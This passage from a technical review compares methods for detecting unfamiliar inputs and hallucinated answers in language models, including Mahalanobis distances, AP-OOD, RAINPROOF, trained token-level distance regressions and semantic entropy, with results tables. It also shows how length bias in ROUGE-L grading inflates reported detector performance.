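| Legal text | 0.389 | 48.8% | 0.781 |
| Medical text | 0.840 | 33.5% | 0.643 |
| Koran | 0.957 | 32.6% | 0.491 |

BLEURT is an automatic quality score, and higher is better. The legal sentences shared more vocabulary with the training data than the held-out sentences did, and the model translated them better than any other test set. Ren and colleagues suggest that this overlap contributed to the low AUROC. If so, the OOD score was arguably correct, and the mistake was in labeling legal text OOD because it comes from a different collection. Rejecting that text would have meant losing the model's best translations.

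### What averages and single Gaussians hide

Averaging a text's token embeddings can remove the evidence that the text is novel. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with two-token texts and two-dimensional embeddings. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to about (0, 0), so distances between averages cannot separate the two groups.

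A squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared deviations along a set of directions. For each direction w, AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which a token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w · z), so tokens that point along w count most. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average along w is 1.93 for a familiar text and 0 for an unfamiliar one. With β = 0, all tokens count equally and the method can reproduce the ordinary distance. AP-OOD can learn the directions from familiar texts alone or use examples of unfamiliar ones as well.

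Hofmann and colleagues repeated the PEGASUS test with AP-OOD. Using input embeddings to detect CNN and Daily Mail articles, AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for the Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that admits 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD admitted 13% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 92% for the Mahalanobis distance. Translation remained difficult. AP-OOD still admitted 70% of unfamiliar inputs on average, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

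Hofmann and colleagues report figures for perplexity and the input distance that are close to those of Ren and colleagues, but their AUROC for the output Mahalanobis distance on CNN and Daily Mail is 0.627, compared with 0.944 in the earlier paper. A possible cause is that Ren and colleagues fitted the task Gaussian to reference summaries, whereas Hofmann and colleagues describe using embeddings of generated ones. If PEGASUS sometimes writes stock phrases for BBC articles too, those phrases would count as normal under a Gaussian fitted to its own summaries. Hofmann and colleagues also leave out the relative distance, whose output version had an AUROC of 0.958 in the original test, slightly above AP-OOD's 0.935.

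In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) object to fitting a single Gaussian to a generator's embeddings. A classifier can fit one mean per class, but a generator's training texts have no class labels. Plots of a translation model's embeddings also show several separate clusters, so a single mean may fall in a gap between them, as in the earlier example of lost-card messages.

Their method works without access to embeddings, so it suits models that people can reach only through an online service, provided that the service returns full token probabilities. At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. RAINPROOF averages these distributions over the whole output and compares the result q with the average p from each of a set of familiar texts, using the Rényi divergence:

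D_α(p ‖ q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ_i p_i^α · q_i^(1−α)

The setting α controls how much improbable tokens count. The novelty score is the smallest divergence from any familiar text, so it depends on the nearest example rather than on their centre. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the familiar texts have averages of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). With α = 0.5, a new text at (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), halfway between them, scores 0.18, and a text that has the same average as either familiar text scores 0.

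A second version needs no familiar texts and measures how far each token distribution is from uniform. Its justification is less clear, because Darrin and colleagues describe the quantity both as a measure of normality and as an anomaly score. They tested both versions on translation models given text in a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, or from a new domain, and on a dialogue model given other kinds of conversation.

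| Score | AUROC, new language | AUROC, new domain | AUROC, new dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| RAINPROOF, familiar texts | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| RAINPROOF, no familiar texts | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The results only partly support the objection. Comparing each text with the nearest familiar one worked clearly better than the single Gaussian on new domains and slightly better on dialogue, but worse on new languages. A Gaussian that fits the clusters poorly can evidently still separate text in a new language from them.

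### Selective generation

In selective generation, the system estimates the quality of each output and withholds those with the lowest estimates, because refusing every unfamiliar document would discard many good summaries. To test this, Ren and colleagues had crowd workers rate PEGASUS's summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings were about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues.

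The next table shows how well each score agrees with the ratings, using Kendall's τ. τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Separate model that checks consistency with the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |
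| Output, relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Output, logistic regression | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Perplexity and output relative distance, ranks added | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the relative distance barely predicts summary quality. It becomes useful when the sources are mixed, partly because it distinguishes the sources that PEGASUS summarizes badly. It also correlates with quality within the chat dialogues, where its τ was 0.314, compared with 0.068 for perplexity.

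The logistic regression detected CNN and Daily Mail articles better than the relative distance did, but it predicted summary quality less well. It gives similar scores to chat dialogues and to news from outlets other than the BBC, although PEGASUS summarizes the news much better. The relative distance places this news between BBC articles and dialogues. A score that only has to separate two groups can reach a high AUROC without measuring how unfamiliar a text is.

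As in the hybrid score for classifiers, converting the two measures to ranks puts them on the same scale, so they can be added. Suppose a copyright notice ranks at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance, and an ordinary summary ranks at the 50th and 40th. A system using perplexity alone would withhold the summary first. With both measures, the notice's ranks add up to 115 and the summary's to 90, so the system would withhold the notice first. In translation, adding the ranks of perplexity and the input distance raised τ from 0.286 to 0.361, slightly above the 0.336 of COMET, a separate model trained on human judgments of translations.

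Filtering by novelty alone may not improve the average quality of the remaining outputs, as results from Darrin and colleagues show. They set each threshold to remove about 20% of familiar inputs and measured BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference, on the outputs that remained. For new domains, the Mahalanobis distance removed 63% of the unfamiliar inputs, yet average BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.4. The version of RAINPROOF that uses familiar texts removed as many and left the average almost unchanged, at 46.3. Likelihood was the weakest detector of new domains in their table, but it raised the average to 50.9. Part of that gain may reflect extra tuning, because they fine-tuned the translation model further for the likelihood baseline. But the pattern agrees with the results on legal text, where an input's novelty was also an unreliable guide to the quality of the output.

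### Questions from another dataset

Mistakes are easier to count in question answering, since an answer is usually right or wrong. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are phrases from Wikipedia passages. They tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, between 40% and 48% of the questions in four of the other datasets, and 18% of those in SearchQA, which uses snippets from web searches.

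Softmax confidence was misleading when questions came from mixed sources. At a confidence of 0.6, the model correctly answered about 80% of SQuAD questions and 45% of questions from other sources. A single threshold therefore rejects too many familiar questions and accepts too many unfamiliar ones.

Their remedy is a calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the first model's answer is correct. The calibrator is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its only inputs are the passage length, the answer length and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of the other datasets, then tested it with a different unfamiliar dataset. The table shows the share of questions each system can answer while keeping a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

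| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The detector had the same design, inputs and training questions as the calibrator, but learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD instead of whether the answer was right. It did not use embeddings, so its poor result is not direct evidence against distance scores. However, the accuracies limit what any detector can achieve. A system that used only a perfect detector of SQuAD questions could answer all of them (half the test) at 81% accuracy, then a few unfamiliar ones before accuracy fell to 80%. It would answer about 51% of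 the questions in total, fewer than with the calibrator. It could not reach 90% accuracy, because it could not tell which SQuAD answers were wrong.

The calibrator's advantage over softmax confidence nearly disappears when all questions come from one source, and the calibrator improves most when its extra training data resemble the unfamiliar test data. Passage length is a useful input partly because it differs between datasets, so the calibrator also learns something about novelty. Neither the calibrator nor softmax confidence was much use for recognizing questions that the passage does not answer. These questions closely resemble answerable ones, so they should be hard to detect with a distance score too.

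Vazhentsev and colleagues tested distances on T5, an encoder-decoder model that answered factual questions from memory. They treated RuBQ, a set of questions about facts in the Wikidata database, as familiar. The Mahalanobis distance of the input had an AUROC of 1.00 for the same questions in Russian, 0.95 for questions with their words shuffled, and 0.87 for Mintaka, another English set. The output distance had lower AUROCs of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.74, respectively. This is the reverse of the result for CNN and Daily Mail summaries, perhaps because a short answer such as "France" contains little information about the question.

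But a larger version of the same model correctly answered only 17% of the familiar RuBQ questions and 12% of the Mintaka questions. Even if a perfect novelty detector rejected every unfamiliar question, about 83% of the remaining answers would be wrong.

### When different problems have the same answer

Short outputs cause even more trouble in mathematics. "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4, so the output embedding may not show which problem the model solved. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, call this pattern collapse. Input embeddings can also be misleading. A sentence encoder gave "2+3+4=?" a cosine similarity of 0.65 with "8-0+9=?" but 0.83 with "x^2*y^3*x^4=?", which requires algebra.

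Wang and colleagues therefore look at the path an embedding takes through the layers. They average the output tokens' vectors at each layer, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance M_l to the familiar embeddings at that layer, and average the changes between neighbouring layers:

TV score = (1/L) · Σ_l |M_l − M_(l−1)|

where L is the number of layers. If an output has distances of 100, 102, 101 and 100 at successive layers, its score is 1.3. If the distances are 100, 160, 90 and 100, the score is 46.7, although both paths begin and end at the same distance. The formula has a blind spot, since an output at a constant distance of 900 would score 0.

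They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 360 arithmetic word problems. After about the 20th of its 32 layers, embeddings of familiar problems changed less, while those of unfamiliar problems kept changing. The table gives AUROC for other sets of elementary word problems and for harder mathematics, such as algebra and geometry.

| Score | Other word problems | Harder mathematics |
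|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.594 | 0.856 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.603 | 0.759 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.445 | 0.749 |
| TV score | 0.926 | 0.988 |

The gain is large, although the familiar test set has only 240 problems. With GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, the gap on the other word problems was narrower, at 0.949 for the TV score and 0.832 for the input distance. The TV score was much worse at predicting whether an answer was right. For Llama 2, its Kendall's τ with correctness was about 0.16, which is weak but roughly twice that of the best baseline.

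### Unfamiliar compared with what?

Hofmann and colleagues define an input as OOD if its probability under the training distribution falls below a threshold. For the translator that Ren and colleagues trained, the distribution is a known set of sentence pairs. For PEGASUS, applying the definition requires choosing whether to count the pretraining data. CNN articles are outside XSum, but the model was pretrained on a great deal of other text before it was tuned on XSum's BBC articles. For a general-purpose chatbot, developers often do not disclose the pretraining data, which may include examples of almost every common kind of text.

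Darrin and colleagues asked BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, to translate into English and treated German as unfamiliar because the developers had not deliberately included it. RAINPROOF, given familiar texts for comparison, had an AUROC of 0.71 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.66, both far below their results for translators built for one language pair. The familiar inputs came from many languages, so one more may have stood out less. A large web corpus may also contain some German by accident.

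Wang and colleagues could not inspect Llama 2's pretraining data either. They relied partly on earlier studies that found no leakage of two of their test sets, and partly on a rule that a dataset counts as OOD if it is too hard for the base model. This rule uses difficulty as a stand-in for novelty, but a model can fail at long multiplication after training on millions of examples, and can solve a new puzzle. If OOD means "too hard for the model", a good detector should also predict mistakes, which the TV score does only weakly.

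In the T5 test, questions counted as "familiar" if they came from RuBQ, even though the model had not been trained on that dataset. The labels therefore reflected the researchers' choice of reference set rather than what the model was trained on.

A bank that runs its chatbot on a general-purpose model can fit a Gaussian to embeddings of its customers' messages and flag any message that lies far from them. It would flag "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?", although the model was surely trained on many questions about the weather. The score is useful for identifying requests outside the service the bank intends to offer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about the subject. To predict mistakes, the bank would do better to follow Kamath and colleagues and train a calibrator on answers that people have checked.

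Distance from the pretraining data probably still matters at the extremes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that large language models tolerate mild shifts because their training data are broad, but can fail abruptly on another language or highly specialized jargon. A reference set of ordinary bank messages cannot show where such failures begin, because it contains no information about the pretraining data. The experiments on summarization, translation and mathematics described here also used much older models than today's chatbots. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and even the 2026 test of AP-OOD on summaries used PEGASUS, from 2020.

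## Can distances between hidden states detect hallucinations?

A hallucination is fluent text that is false or that its source does not support. Suppose the bank runs its chatbot on a large language model, and the chatbot tells a customer that a replacement card takes three days when it really takes seven. The request is familiar, so a novelty score for the input should not flag it. But while the model writes the answer, it computes hidden states, which are the embeddings of every token at every layer. Several groups have tried to detect mistakes from distances among these embeddings.

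### Whole-answer distances

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) tested the most direct approach in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They averaged the decoder's final-layer vectors over each answer's tokens, fitted one Gaussian to 1,000 training examples from each dataset, and ranked new answers by squared Mahalanobis distance from its mean.

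Their measure of success is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A program discards answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

If one of four answers is wrong, the program records the average quality after discarding none, one, two and three of them. A random order gives 0.75 on average each time, for a sum of 3. A perfect order discards the wrong answer first and gives 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, for a sum of 3.75. A score that discards the wrong answer second gives 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, and its PRR is 0.56. A score that never discards the wrong answer has a PRR of −1.44. A PRR of 1 is therefore perfect, 0 is chance, and a misleading score can do much worse than chance.

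The table gives the average PRR over four question-answering datasets. The simple baseline, sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated.

| Score | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.10 | 0.14 |
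| Hybrid of Mahalanobis distance and sequence probability | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The distances were almost useless, and the hybrid did no better on average than the baseline it contains. On TriviaQA, the Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of −0.14 with both models, so discarding the most distant answers was worse than discarding answers at random. The distances were informative only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Even there, the Mahalanobis distance had lower PRRs with the two models (0.29 and 0.38) than sequence probability did (0.35 and 0.47).

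### Why a false answer can look typical

There is a plausible argument that distances should detect hallucinations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) links hallucination closely to epistemic uncertainty, because a model is more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the knowledge to answer. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software behind the benchmark, describes density scores such as the Mahalanobis distance as capturing only epistemic uncertainty.

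The Gaussian describes text, so it may miss gaps in the model's knowledge of facts. "Your card will arrive in three working days" and "Your card will arrive in seven working days" have the same topic, style and grammar. Their embeddings probably lie at similar distances from those of other bank answers, although only one of them is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that a hallucinated answer's embedding need not be atypical, because the same generator produces correct answers.

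The benchmark also contained little novelty to detect, because the reference examples and the test questions came from the same datasets. In text classification, distances detected mistakes even then, probably helped by the tight class clusters that fine-tuning creates. The generators that Vashurin and colleagues tested were not fine-tuned on the tasks and lack such clusters.

### Token distances at every layer

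Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measure the distance from correct answers instead of from typical text. Their method has six steps:

1. The language model answers a set of training prompts. An automatic metric grades the answers, and a program splits them into two parts.
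2. The program keeps the answers in the first part that pass a quality threshold. At each layer, it fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of all the tokens in these answers.
3. For each answer in the second part, it computes every token's squared Mahalanobis distance at every layer and averages over the tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each answer becomes 32 numbers.
4. Distances at different layers can be highly correlated, which makes a regression prone to overfitting. Principal component analysis therefore reduces the numbers to ten.
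5. A linear regression learns to predict the answer's grade from these ten numbers. It can also take the sequence probability as an eleventh input.
6. The program fits the Gaussians again, using the good answers from both parts.

The split keeps the regression from training on distances that are unrealistically small because the Gaussian was fitted to the same embeddings. The relative version of the method also subtracts each token's distance to a background Gaussian fitted to tokens the model generated for other prompts.

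Averaging the distances of individual tokens gives a less noisy score than averaging their embeddings and computing one distance. Suppose that token embeddings have 768 dimensions and are independent and Gaussian, and that one token in a 50-token answer deviates enough to add 500 to its own squared distance. The answer's score then rises by 10 on average with either method. But the scores of ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 39 when embeddings are averaged and only 5.5 when distances are averaged, so the unusual token is much easier to detect with averaged distances. Tokens in real text are correlated, so the actual benefit should be smaller.

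Tests of single layers, without the regression, support both changes. Token distances beat whole-answer distances on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat dialogues to summarize, where the two performed about equally. Token distances usually worked best in the middle layers, but computing whole-answer distances from inner layers did not help. Fitting the Gaussians only to good answers also improved the PRR, by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

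The threshold for counting an answer as good had little effect on performance on most datasets. On MedQUAD, a threshold of 0.3 was clearly best, because 0.1 let in wrong answers and 0.8 excluded right ones. Performance was also stable with more than five principal components.

### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. The table gives the PRR on five of them, with Llama's result first and Gemma's second. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, SciQ contains science questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. SAR compares several sampled answers, and SAPLMA is a small neural network trained to recognize wrong answers directly from a middle layer's embeddings. All distances in the table are relative.

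| Score | CoQA | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.78 |
| SAR | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.70 |
| SAPLMA | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.39 / 0.53 | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.11 / 0.46 | 0.48 / 0.54 |
| Regression on distances | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
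| Regression on distances and probability | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| Rank-based hybrid of distances and probability | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.61 / 0.76 |

The trained distances are far better than the whole-answer distances in the earlier benchmark. Used alone, however, they beat sequence probability in only two of ten comparisons on these datasets. Adding the probability to the regression raises that to five. The most striking gain is on MMLU with Llama, where the combined score is 0.82 although its two parts score only 0.41 and 0.50. With Gemma, the combined score is slightly worse than probability alone.

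Distances are more useful for longer outputs, where sequence probability often fails. On PubMedQA, which asks for long answers to biomedical questions, sequence probability had a PRR of −0.01 with Llama and −0.21 with Gemma, while distances alone scored 0.21 and 0.30. On GSM8K, distances alone scored 0.61 and 0.55, compared with 0.38 and 0.43 for sequence probability. But on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, distances had a PRR near zero for factual support, while perplexity reached 0.24 with Llama.

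With both models, the regression on distances and probability had the best average rank of the 14 scores in the main comparison. This average favours methods that work on long outputs, because five datasets with long outputs count twice, once for each of two quality metrics. The relative distance was not always better than the plain distance. On MMLU, a regression on plain distances reached 0.62 and 0.66, well above the 0.50 and 0.54 in the table.

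The method adds 5 to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while scores that sample five answers add 315 to 700%. However, it needs graded answers for training. Vazhentsev and colleagues used 2,000 to 5,000 for most datasets, but 200 to 500 gave nearly the same performance on most of them.

### Checking single claims

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones to distrust. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore also tested their method on individual claims written by Mistral 7B.

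The strongest baseline was claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each token in a claim, CCP uses a separate inference model to classify the language model's likely alternatives as preserving or contradicting the claim's meaning. If the bank's chatbot writes "The branch opened in 1962", replacing "opened" with "launched" does not count as uncertainty about the fact, but replacing "1962" with "1963" does.

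| Score | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | 0.620 | 0.271 |
| SAPLMA | 0.489 | 0.166 |
| Regression on distances | 0.647 | 0.275 |
| CCP | 0.716 | 0.388 |
| Regression on distances and CCP | 0.739 | 0.414 |
| Rank-based hybrid | 0.750 | 0.410 |

Distances alone barely improve on the probability of the claim. They add a little to CCP, which is already much better than either.

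### How much of the credit belongs to distance?

The method uses labels of answer quality twice, first to select good answers for the Gaussians and again to train the regression to predict grades. The regression can also give one layer's distance a negative weight, so that a larger distance makes an answer look more reliable. The final score is therefore a trained predictor of mistakes that uses distances as inputs, and it is not necessarily distance aware in the sense defined earlier.

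SAPLMA also learns from graded answers but uses the embeddings directly, so comparing it with the regression on relative distances helps to separate the effect of the distances from that of the graded answers. Without sequence probability as an input, the regression beat SAPLMA in 13 of 16 comparisons with Llama but only 7 of 16 with Gemma. Its advantage looks larger in the main results because there the regression also uses sequence probability, while SAPLMA does not.

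SAPLMA may also have been a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues tested it on the similar LLaMA-3 8B and reported a PRR of 0.73 on TriviaQA, while Vazhentsev and colleagues found 0.52. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, had nearly the same PRR in both studies (0.65 and 0.67), so the difference probably comes from how each group trained SAPLMA.

The strongest evidence for distances comes from transfer to new tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues left out one dataset at a time, trained each detector on 400 answers from each of the others, and tested it on the one left out. The table gives the PRR with Llama, first when training and test data came from the same dataset and then after transfer.

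| Score | TruthfulQA | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, no training | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| SAPLMA | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.09 | 0.48 → −0.10 |
| Regression on distances and probability | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.54 → 0.60 | 0.82 → 0.68 |
| Rank-based hybrid | 0.31 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.61 → 0.77 |

SAPLMA lost nearly all its value on new datasets, while the hybrid kept its value and improved on MMLU. On TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, however, the hybrid only matched sequence probability, so some of its robustness comes from the probability it includes. The gains on SciQ and MMLU must come from the distances or from how the hybrid combines them with probability.

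Even these gains may come more from the regression's small size than from its use of distance. The regression has ten or eleven inputs, while SAPLMA takes a 4,096-number embedding from Llama and can overfit its training data much more easily. A fair test would train the same regression on ten principal components of the embeddings themselves, with sequence probability as an extra input, but Vazhentsev and colleagues do not report this comparison.

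### Spread among several answers

Some scores need no training data because they measure distances between several answers to the same question rather than the distance to a reference set. If the bank's chatbot gives a different delivery time whenever a customer asks, it probably hasn't learned the right one.

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. In a simple version, each group's probability is its share of the answers. If nine of ten answers are "seven days" and one is "three", the entropy is 0.33. It is 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning and 0 if all ten agree. A model that repeats the same mistake every time therefore gets the lowest possible uncertainty. Kang and colleagues point out that sampling at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, can also lower the measured uncertainty, because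 it makes answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

EigenScore measures the spread among embeddings instead. It takes the middle-layer embedding of the last token in each of B answers, subtracts from each embedding the mean of its own coordinates, and forms a B × B matrix C of their dot products. The score is

EigenScore = (1/B) · Σ_i log λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of C + αI, and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithms finite. Take two answers whose embeddings have length 1 after the subtraction, and let α be 0.001. If the embeddings are identical, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.1. If they are perpendicular, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. Effective rank is a related measure that estimates how many dimensions a set of embeddings occupies. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and 2 if they spread equally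 in two perpendicular directions.

Kang and colleagues compared several kinds of score on LLaMA-3 8B. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers or, for biographies, wrong claims.

| Score | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| EigenScore | 0.711 | 0.689 | 0.636 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

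Training on labelled answers clearly helps with short questions and mathematics. SAPLMA, which is trained this way, leads on those two tasks but not on biographies, where asking the model how confident it is works best. EigenScore, which measures the spread in hidden states, does worse on all three tasks than semantic entropy, which compares the answers' meanings.

### Answer length and automatic grading

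Testing a hallucination detector requires knowing which answers are wrong, and many studies use ROUGE-L to decide. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and computes an F1 score from its length. Studies often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. If the reference answer is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is Paris" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, because only one of its six words matches. Its F1 is 0.29, so it is counted as a hallucination.

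*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human judgments of 200 answers. Human annotators found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini marked. Both caught 96% of the wrong answers. The sample deliberately includes difficult cases, such as the many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both should be more accurate on ordinary answers.

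The detectors look better or worse depending on the grader. The next table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from real web searches.

| Score | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy rises from last place to first. The paper reports perplexity's fall in AUROC as 45.9%, but that is the difference divided by the lower AUROC. Relative to the original 0.852, the fall is 31%.

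Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores even if they are correct, so a detector that responds to length will appear to find hallucinations. EigenScore had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.89 for Mistral 7B, and effective rank had correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. When the researchers showed the models five example answers and used the language-model judge, the average length of the sampled answers performed about as well as EigenScore, with AUROCs of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.69 for EigenScore.

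This affects the token-distance results too. For most datasets, Vazhentsev and colleagues graded the answers with AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another. If AlignScore gives some kinds of answer higher scores regardless of their truth, the regression can learn that bias, which will then improve its evaluation results. The MMLU and GSM8K results are safer evidence because they use plain accuracy. The version of the method that combines distances and probability clearly beat sequence probability on GSM8K with both models, but on MMLU it did so only with Llama.

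### Which scores track hallucination?

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on three models and four tasks. One task uses summaries and other texts in which human annotators marked every statement that the supplied documents did not support, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it lacks support. The other tasks test short factual answers, long factual answers, and whether a model refuses to describe something that does not exist.

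The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Both were computed for whole inputs or answers, so the result confirms the earlier failure but does not test the trained token-level method. CCP and CocoaMSP, which combines sequence probability with agreement among sampled answers, had the best balance of average performance and consistency.

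No score worked well for every model and task. For a given model, the rankings of the scores on two tasks were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's τ of about 0.1. For a given task, the rankings agreed better across models, with τ between 0.30 and 0.71. A developer should therefore choose a score by testing it on the intended task, even if it has already been tested on the same model with other tasks.

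Length remained a strong predictor of hallucination even with human labels. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score for that model and task. Unlike the effect of ROUGE-L, this partly reflects a real risk, because a long response has more opportunities for mistakes. For example, if each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing a mistake, a 3-sentence response would contain at least one 27% of the time, and an 18-sentence response 85% of the time.

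A detector should still provide information beyond the number of tokens in a response. Agnimo and colleagues tested this by comparing only responses of similar length. Sequence probability and CCP remained informative for Mistral 7B, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75, but fell to about chance or below for both Llama models. The paper also cites Santilli and colleagues (2025) among recent studies showing that comparisons between uncertainty scores depend on response length and on how researchers define correctness. The choice between two language-model judges mattered less. On long answers, one judge found fewer hallucinations than the other, but the comparison between scores barely changed.

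### Larger models and access to activations

The tests of distance scores described here used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues list the lack of tests on much larger models as a limitation of their method. The scores that work best may differ for more capable models. Kang and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, a model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 with LLaMA-3 8B but 0.84 with GPT-4o-mini, where it outperformed semantic entropy.

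If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 10-token answer, a score averaged over all the tokens mostly reflects the reasoning. Kang and colleagues address this problem for token probabilities with a method called UQAC, which follows the model's attention back from the final answer to the reasoning tokens that mattered most. A distance score could be computed from tokens selected in the same way.

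Computing distances between hidden states also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services usually do not provide, so Kang and colleagues have no results for SAPLMA or EigenScore with GPT-4o-mini. A bank that hosts an open model can compute these scores, as can the company that runs a closed one. A customer of a closed service could pass the finished answer through a smaller open model and use its embeddings. But Vashurin and colleagues warn against taking token probabilities from a substitute model in a similar way, because that model might have written something quite different, and its uncertainty about the text may not match that of the model that wrote it.

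## Does pretraining make explicit distance constraints unnecessary?

When Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, they left the transformer layers unconstrained because they found that pretraining had already made BERT good at preserving distances between inputs. If that holds in general, a developer can skip spectral normalization and measure distances in a pretrained model. The argument is that pretrained embeddings already keep unlike inputs apart, and that spectral normalization then adds little. The evidence for the first claim is good when the kind of text changes, but weaker when only the meaning does. The second claim is harder to judge because most ablations of spectral normalization use image networks that had no broad pretraining.

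"Keep apart" can also have a weaker or a stronger meaning. In the weaker sense, the question about rain has a different embedding from every banking message, so a classifier trained on both kinds could separate them. This is enough to rule out feature collapse. A distance score depends on the stronger sense, in which the question also lies farther from the banking messages than they typically lie from one another, in the directions that the score weights most. Pretraining often achieves only the weaker separation.

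### Pretrained transformers and their predecessors

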